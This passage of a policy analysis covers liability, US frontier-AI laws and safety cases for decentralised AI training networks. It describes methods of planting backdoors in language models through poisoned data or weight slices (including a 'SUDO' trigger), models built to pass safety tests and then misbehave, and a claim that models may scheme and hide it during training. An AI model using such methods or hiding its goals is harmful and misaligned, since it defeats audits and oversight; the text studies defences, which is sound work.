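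This second test doesn't depend on compute, so a few hundred poisoned examples could be enough to meet it. Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that every new provider under the AI Act is also a new manufacturer. That would work with their own broader test, but with the Commission's one-third rule it would protect nearly every post-training network from claims as a manufacturer of the modified model. A court has good reason to keep the tests separate, because the Commission wrote its rule to spare small developers paperwork, not to decide who compensates an injured person.

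If more than one party is liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. Suppose a defective model injures someone, causing €100,000 in damage, and the coordinator and the seller of a poisoned adapter are both liable, but the seller is identified only by a cryptographic key. The victim can claim the full €100,000 from the coordinator, which then has to find the seller to recover any of it. The coordinator can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that an outsider's sabotage contributed to the harm.

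A contributor could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. An adapter that becomes part of the finished model seems to fit that description. A rollout fits it less well, because the model learns from the text but doesn't contain it as a separate part. A grader is more like a factory tool than a component. Component makers have a defence if the defect resulted from the main manufacturer's instructions, which should help someone who correctly ran the coordinator's software. No court has yet applied these rules to training data.

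**Evidence.** Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include a coordinator's logs, rollouts and failed checks. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or its causal role if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. A coordinator that keeps fewer records would have less to disclose, but it could still face this second presumption, and good records could be its best defence.

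The coordinator might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that some member states may exclude. If the defect were a well-hidden backdoor, the poor results of experts in auditing games would support this argument. The argument would be much weaker if the coordinator could have found the poisoned data by reading it.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data is commercial. A volunteer project like OpenAssistant would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes a free model to attract customers for its paid services might not be. The directive doesn't settle how courts should treat a free release that raises the price of a company's tokens.

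Some victims still have a claim despite the exclusion. If a business builds a non-commercial open model into its own product, the business, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the model.

### Frontier laws in three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Covered developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting critical safety incidents.

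None of the networks in this account comes close to the compute limit. Covenant-72B used about 200 times less, and INTELLECT-2 used nearly 30 times less, even counting its base model's pretraining. If decentralised runs again grew 20-fold a year, a run could pass the limit in less than two years.

A post-training network might not qualify as a frontier developer under California's law, even if it started from a frontier model. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, but its definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the developer itself used, or intended to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, a network that used 10²³ operations to remove a frontier model's refusals would fall outside the law. The coordinator of a large pretraining run would probably qualify, even if outsiders owned all the machines, because it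 would have started the training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law more closely, and like that law, it reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits won't cover today's training networks, because none is a large frontier developer.

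California's whistleblower protections cover employees who work on serious safety risks. An anonymous miner who noticed that a coordinator was ignoring poisoned rollouts wouldn't be an employee, so the law probably wouldn't protect them.

State negligence law has no compute limit, so a coordinator could still face a claim that it released a model carelessly.

### When token holders can be liable

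Some networks have no company that clearly runs them. US courts have begun to consider a similar problem with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members usually decide by voting with tokens. None of the three best-known cases concerns AI.

| Case | Court and date | Stage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | Northern District of California, December 2022 and June 2023 | Delivery of the lawsuit, then default judgment | The regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association; the DAO had to pay $643,542 |
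| *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* | Southern District of California, March 2023 | Motion to dismiss | The DAO was plausibly a general partnership with token holders as partners |
| *Samuels v. Lido DAO* | Northern District of California, November 2024 | Motion to dismiss | The DAO was plausibly a general partnership; three of four investors could be partners |

The first two cases involve essentially the same organisation. The company bZeroX ran a trading and lending platform, then handed control to a DAO in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, accused the DAO of offering illegal trades. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so the judge ruled by default after finding that the regulator had properly delivered the lawsuit through the DAO's website and online forum. The judgment against the DAO also banned it from trading and ordered its website to close. The court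 didn't decide whether individual token holders had to pay.

In a separate settlement with the company's two founders, the CFTC held them personally liable as members of the association and defined the members as holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this definition would punish people for taking part in governance. The settlement shows whom a regulator might pursue, though it isn't a court ruling.

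In the bZx case, users sued after a hacker stole about $55 million. They argued that the DAO had been negligent and that its token holders were partners. When people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, they can form a general partnership without a written agreement or even an intention to form one. The judge found it plausible that the token holders were partners because they could vote on how to run the platform and what to do with its funds. But at this early stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't establish that any holder owed money.

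In the Lido case, an investor who lost money on the DAO's tokens claimed that the DAO had sold them illegally. The judge allowed the claim to proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the investor had plausibly alleged that they helped run the DAO. The judge dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the investor had alleged too little about its involvement. Merely investing in a DAO therefore wasn't enough to make a firm a partner.

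None of these decisions suggests that someone becomes a partner just by working for a network. A grail miner who generates rollouts for payment, without a vote, looks more like a supplier. California's partnership law supports this view, because a share of the profits normally suggests that someone is a partner, but not if the share is payment for services. That could change if the miner kept tokens that carried votes and used them to help run the network.

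The partnership argument is weaker for Bittensor's token holders than for those in the bZx case, because Bittensor's holders can't yet vote on the blockchain. A planned reform would give votes to large holders and subnet owners, who might then be easier to describe as partners, though a plaintiff would also have to show that they jointly owned a business.

Long's proposal to make contributors part-owners with a say in the model carries a greater risk. If a court found that they were partners, each could be liable for the partnership's whole debt. Suppose a contributor owned 0.1% of a model that caused $1 million in damage. Their share would be $1,000, but the victim could pursue them for the full amount after trying to collect from the partnership's own assets. The contributor would then have to recover anything they paid beyond their share from the other partners, many of whom might be anonymous.

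A network can reduce this risk by forming a legal entity before it gives contributors a vote. Since 2024, for example, Wyoming has recognised a type of nonprofit association designed for DAOs. Members of such an association aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. A legal entity would also give an injured person a definite party to sue, although they would recover little if it had no assets.

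Limited liability wouldn't protect a contributor who deliberately planted a backdoor, because ordinary law holds people responsible for their own wrongful acts, whether or not they had a vote. But a victim would first have to identify the person behind the key.

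## What safety assurance a network can give

Compensation comes only after harm. Before releasing a model, a coordinator has to convince users, auditors and perhaps a regulator that it is safe enough to use, even if the coordinator doesn't know who helped to train it. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

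### Claims, evidence and assumptions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material such as a test result or a record, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

Suppose an online shop wants a network's coding model to maintain its website. The main claim might be that the model won't destroy customer records. Two smaller claims could support this, that the model rarely deletes data in tests and that it can't change the live records without an employee's approval. The evidence would be the test transcripts and the shop's access settings. The argument depends on the tests resembling the shop's real work and on employees reading what they approve. If an employee approved everything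 without looking, that would be a reason to doubt the argument, which safety engineers call a defeater.

Confidence falls quickly when an argument has many parts that must all be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a case about cyberattacks that had seven such parts. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each:

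0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If we were 90% confident in each part, we would be only 48% confident in the whole. A permissionless network will usually have to assume that no one person controls many of its keys, and it's hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that. Separate arguments for the same claim help, because one can hold if another fails. In the shop's case, the approval rule protects the records even if the tests missed something.

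Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for relying mainly on tests at the time of release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because they didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to cover a system's whole life, from early development to retirement. A training network's safety case would then have to include where the base model came from, what the contributors supplied and which checks failed. The coordinator often can't document early development, because another company trained the base model.

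### When outsiders supply only rollouts

If outsiders only generate rollouts for fixed tasks with checkable answers, the coordinator can defend the claim that the outsiders had almost no more influence on the model's behaviour than the coordinator's own machines would have had.

This assumes that the validators are honest and that, before the trainer uses an answer, they confirm that the right model generated it and recompute its reward. If the coordinator also assigns the questions and the random noise used in sampling, a contributor has very little left to decide.

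Contributors can still choose what to leave out. A contributor could falsely report a crash whenever the model reasoned in a way they disliked, and the model would then learn from too few answers of that kind. The coordinator could give the same questions to another contributor and look for contributors whose missing work follows a pattern.

The full claim would not have been true of either of the two networks that work this way. INTELLECT-2 accepted contributors' own reports of whether code had passed its tests, and grail-v0 trained on rollouts before validators had finished checking them. The claim would also not hold for a rare attack if a network checked only a sample of files, because a single bad file would usually get through.

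Even if the claim is true, the model may be unsafe, because training with a faulty grader would have produced the same bad behavior on the coordinator's own machines. The coordinator therefore has to test the finished model, even if it has already tested the base model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models trained to pass ordinary safety tests and then misbehave after one more training step on 32 harmless examples. Someone has to create this flaw deliberately, but a coordinator that downloads another developer's model can't rule it out by testing the model before training it further.

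### When outsiders also supply data, tasks or graders

Once outsiders write the training material, the coordinator can no longer claim that they had little influence on the model. The strongest claim it can defend is that the model misbehaved less often than a stated rate in a stated set of tests, and that restrictions on the model's use would contain most of the harm from anything the tests missed.

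Barrett and colleagues distinguish three arguments that a model won't cause a certain harm: the model is unable to cause it, outside controls would prevent it, or the model is trustworthy enough not to do it. Trustworthiness is the hardest to defend when contributors are anonymous, because a few hundred examples may be enough to plant a backdoor that tests almost never trigger. Outside controls work better, since the shop's approval rule protects it from sabotage as well as accidents.

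The claim assumes that the tests resemble real use and that users keep the restrictions in place. The part about testing would no longer hold if the model had a trigger that the auditors never tried, and the rest would no longer hold if a user switched off the approval rule.

Publishing the weights makes controls outside the model much harder to rely on, because anyone can then run the model without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore judges an open model by the most a well-resourced user could get it to do through further training. The main safety argument left is that the model is unable to do serious harm. This argument may work for a small mathematics model but not for a strong coding model.

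According to Tse and colleagues, filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data is one of the most durable safeguards for open models. A network that starts with another company's model can't do this because the model has already been pretrained. It can choose a base model whose developer filtered the data, but few developers publish enough about their data for the coordinator to check.

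### When peers exchange weights with no centre

If peers exchange weights and nobody is in charge, the strongest safety claim available is that the network's checks limited the damage from the kinds of attack its developers had tested. This is a claim about the training process, not the model's behaviour. It assumes that most of the participants whose work reaches any honest participant are also honest, but one person could use many keys to pose as many participants and break that assumption.

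The claim is also narrow, because Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against attempts to disrupt training, and CHORUS checks only for planted refusals. Ersoy and colleagues designed a different kind of attack. They divided a model with 1 billion parameters into four slices and gave the attacker the second, so the attacker never saw the training text. The attacker had already used the public base model to train a harmful version of that slice. While the others trained the model on conversations about finance, the attacker added the harmful changes a tenth at a time. The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests that ended with the word "SUDO", and its ordinary prediction error hardly changed.

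Someone could make a stronger claim about a frozen copy of the model. For example, Lidin and colleagues published checkpoints of Covenant-72B, so anyone can test one and write a safety case for it. The case would no longer apply after further training.

Long proposes splitting a model so that nobody holds a full copy, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do it. The slices change form every 30 seconds, so pieces copied at different times don't fit together. This would make it much harder to assemble a full copy, and it adds about 3% to the time the model takes to answer. Outside controls would then be worth relying on again, but without a centre it's unclear who would enforce them.

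### Guarantees from voting

Testing cannot rule out an unknown backdoor, but a vote among separately trained models can limit what a given number of attackers can achieve by any method. Levine and Feizi (2020) proved this for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They divided the training data into groups, trained a model on each group and took a vote among the models, so a poisoned example could affect only one model.

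A training network would need to divide up its contributors instead, because one contributor could otherwise poison every group. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,000 simulated contributors in 500 groups. Even if 100 contributors were malicious, the system was certain to read at least 81% of a set of handwritten digits correctly.

Suppose a network divides its contributors among 100 models and a user asks a dangerous question. Of the models, 70 refuse, 20 comply and 10 do something else, such as asking what the user means. An attacker does best by changing refusals to compliance, because each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other:

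| Altered models | Refuse | Comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | Refuse |
| 24 | 46 | 44 | Refuse |
| 25 | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| 26 | 44 | 46 | Comply |

No 24 altered models can reverse the result. In Levine and Feizi's formula, the number that the vote can withstand is

(70 − 20 − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if a tie counts as compliance and 0 if it counts as refusal, so the result is 24 or 25. The network can calculate this number for every answer and warn the user when a vote is close.

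The main drawback is that all 100 models must run to produce each answer. Training them needn't take much more computing than training one model on all the material, because each learns from only a hundredth of it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained 500 adapters for a small language model that had to choose among 150 software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to change the choice. But on a single graphics processor, each request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

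Each model also learns less from its smaller share of the data, and adding models protects against more attackers only if the models still mostly agree. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the accuracy of Levine and Feizi's method fell from 70% with 50 groups to 56% with 250. The number of altered examples it was guaranteed to withstand fell from nine to five for the median photograph.

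Voting works best when there are only a few possible answers. A hundred models can vote on whether to refuse a request, but if asked for an essay, they will write a hundred different ones. Ghitu and Wicker therefore had the models vote on each token in turn. With 20 models trained on preferences, the basic method guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer when one example was poisoned, and less than one token on average when nine were. They could rule out a particular harmful reply for longer, about 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples.

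Voting protected the models better in practice than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data to make models bring up certain subjects. The most successful attack, which promoted Tesla, worked 49% of the time on a single model but less than 6% of the time on a group of 20. A network could also let 100 models decide whether to answer and have one of them write the answer, but a backdoor in that model could still put harmful code into the answer.

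The guarantee limits the number of altered models, not the number of attackers. One person with 25 keys in different groups could force a tie in the example above, and a 26th would reverse the result. Cao and colleagues assign contributors to groups using permanent user IDs, but contributors to a permissionless network create their own keys, so an attacker could keep generating keys until they had one for each group they wanted. The network could prevent this by drawing the groups at random after registration, but an attacker with 29 keys would still reach about 25 of the 100 groups on average.

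All 100 models would probably also start from the same base model. A backdoor in that model could change every vote, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

### What simpler measures add

Few networks could run 100 models for every answer, so most will need simpler measures. One is for the coordinator to run the final stage of training itself, with its own data and machines. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override what a model learned earlier, so the coordinator's data should come after the contributors'. Most of the experiments had only one run per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

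A trusted final training stage is better at correcting visible habits than hidden ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model passed standard tests but still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure training data. Ersoy and colleagues found that safety training erased their backdoor only when the attacker had added it all at once.

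Controlling the graders probably gives more protection for the effort, because one bad grader can do so much damage. Outsiders could still propose tasks, while the coordinator wrote or approved the graders and ran them on its own machines. But the coordinator's staff would need to understand each subject well enough to recognise a bad grader, and they would also make mistakes.

Given Souly and colleagues' results, a cap on each contributor's share should be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage. If a backdoor takes 250 poisoned examples and the cap is 50, an attacker would need five keys. But collecting a million examples would then take at least 20,000 contributors, which is more than OpenAssistant attracted. A higher cap for contributors who have verified their identity would reduce the number of contributors needed.

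Delaying the release gives auditors time to work, and releasing in stages limits the harm from anything they miss. Z.AI did both with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor it, block users, fix faults and retire it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains.

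Staged release is less useful to a network like INTELLECT-2, whose contributors need the current weights to generate rollouts. Strangers therefore have nearly finished versions of the model before anyone decides whether to release it. If the coordinator adds the safety training last, those versions don't have it. Delay also does little against an attacker who has planted a backdoor, because they can wait until the weights are public to use the trigger.

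Besides allowing rollback, saved checkpoints may reveal problems that the finished model hides. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model might show signs of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) partway through training and then learn to hide them. It calls for outsiders to examine checkpoints, training data, graders and the developer's decisions during the run. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea, but the argument seems sound.

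If a coordinator keeps rolling back to earlier checkpoints and changing the data until a warning sign disappears, it may be selecting for a model that hides the problem. The coordinator should therefore record every rollback and the reason for it, and keep some tests that it doesn't use in these decisions.

All these measures require someone to act on what they reveal. A network should name a body to receive reports from contributors, auditors and users, and give it the power to delay a release, restore a checkpoint or withhold payments. The same body could maintain the safety case and pay outsiders to look for defeaters, which Barrett and colleagues recommend because developers tend to overlook flaws in their own systems. Its budget would need to be independent of whether the model was released on time. Peers with no central organiser would have to agree on such a body before training began,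 which would make their network slightly centralised.

### Central developers use outsiders too

Defenders of open networks can reply that large companies also train their models on work by people they hardly know. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. Mercor, which sells training data and whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

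凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes how Mercor hired a writer, whom the article calls Katya. An AI interviewed her, and the job offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who wrote ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them, which other workers then reviewed. Nobody told her whose model she was helping to train.

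A background check doesn't reveal whether a contractor's training examples contain a backdoor, and a contractor who wanted to plant one could presumably write the same examples an anonymous contributor would. A company that uses contractors' examples therefore needs the same screening and testing as a network, and it has no better grounds for claiming that its model contains no backdoors.

It holds less well for identity and control. Mercor's hiring process makes it much harder for one person to pose as 25 people, and gives an investigator somewhere to start. Clients can also stop using a supplier. Meta paused its work with Mercor after hackers broke into Mercor's systems in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*.

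The same breach shows a disadvantage of collecting names. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data, allegedly including personal details and video interviews. Contractors have filed five lawsuits, according to Futurism. A network that identifies contributors only by their keys holds much less personal data that could leak.

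The biggest difference comes after training, when OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on servers they control. Their safety cases can therefore rely on monitoring and on the power to withdraw a model. A company that publishes its weights loses most of this advantage, even if it knows who every contractor is. An open network's advantage is that it can let anyone search its records for defeaters in its safety case.
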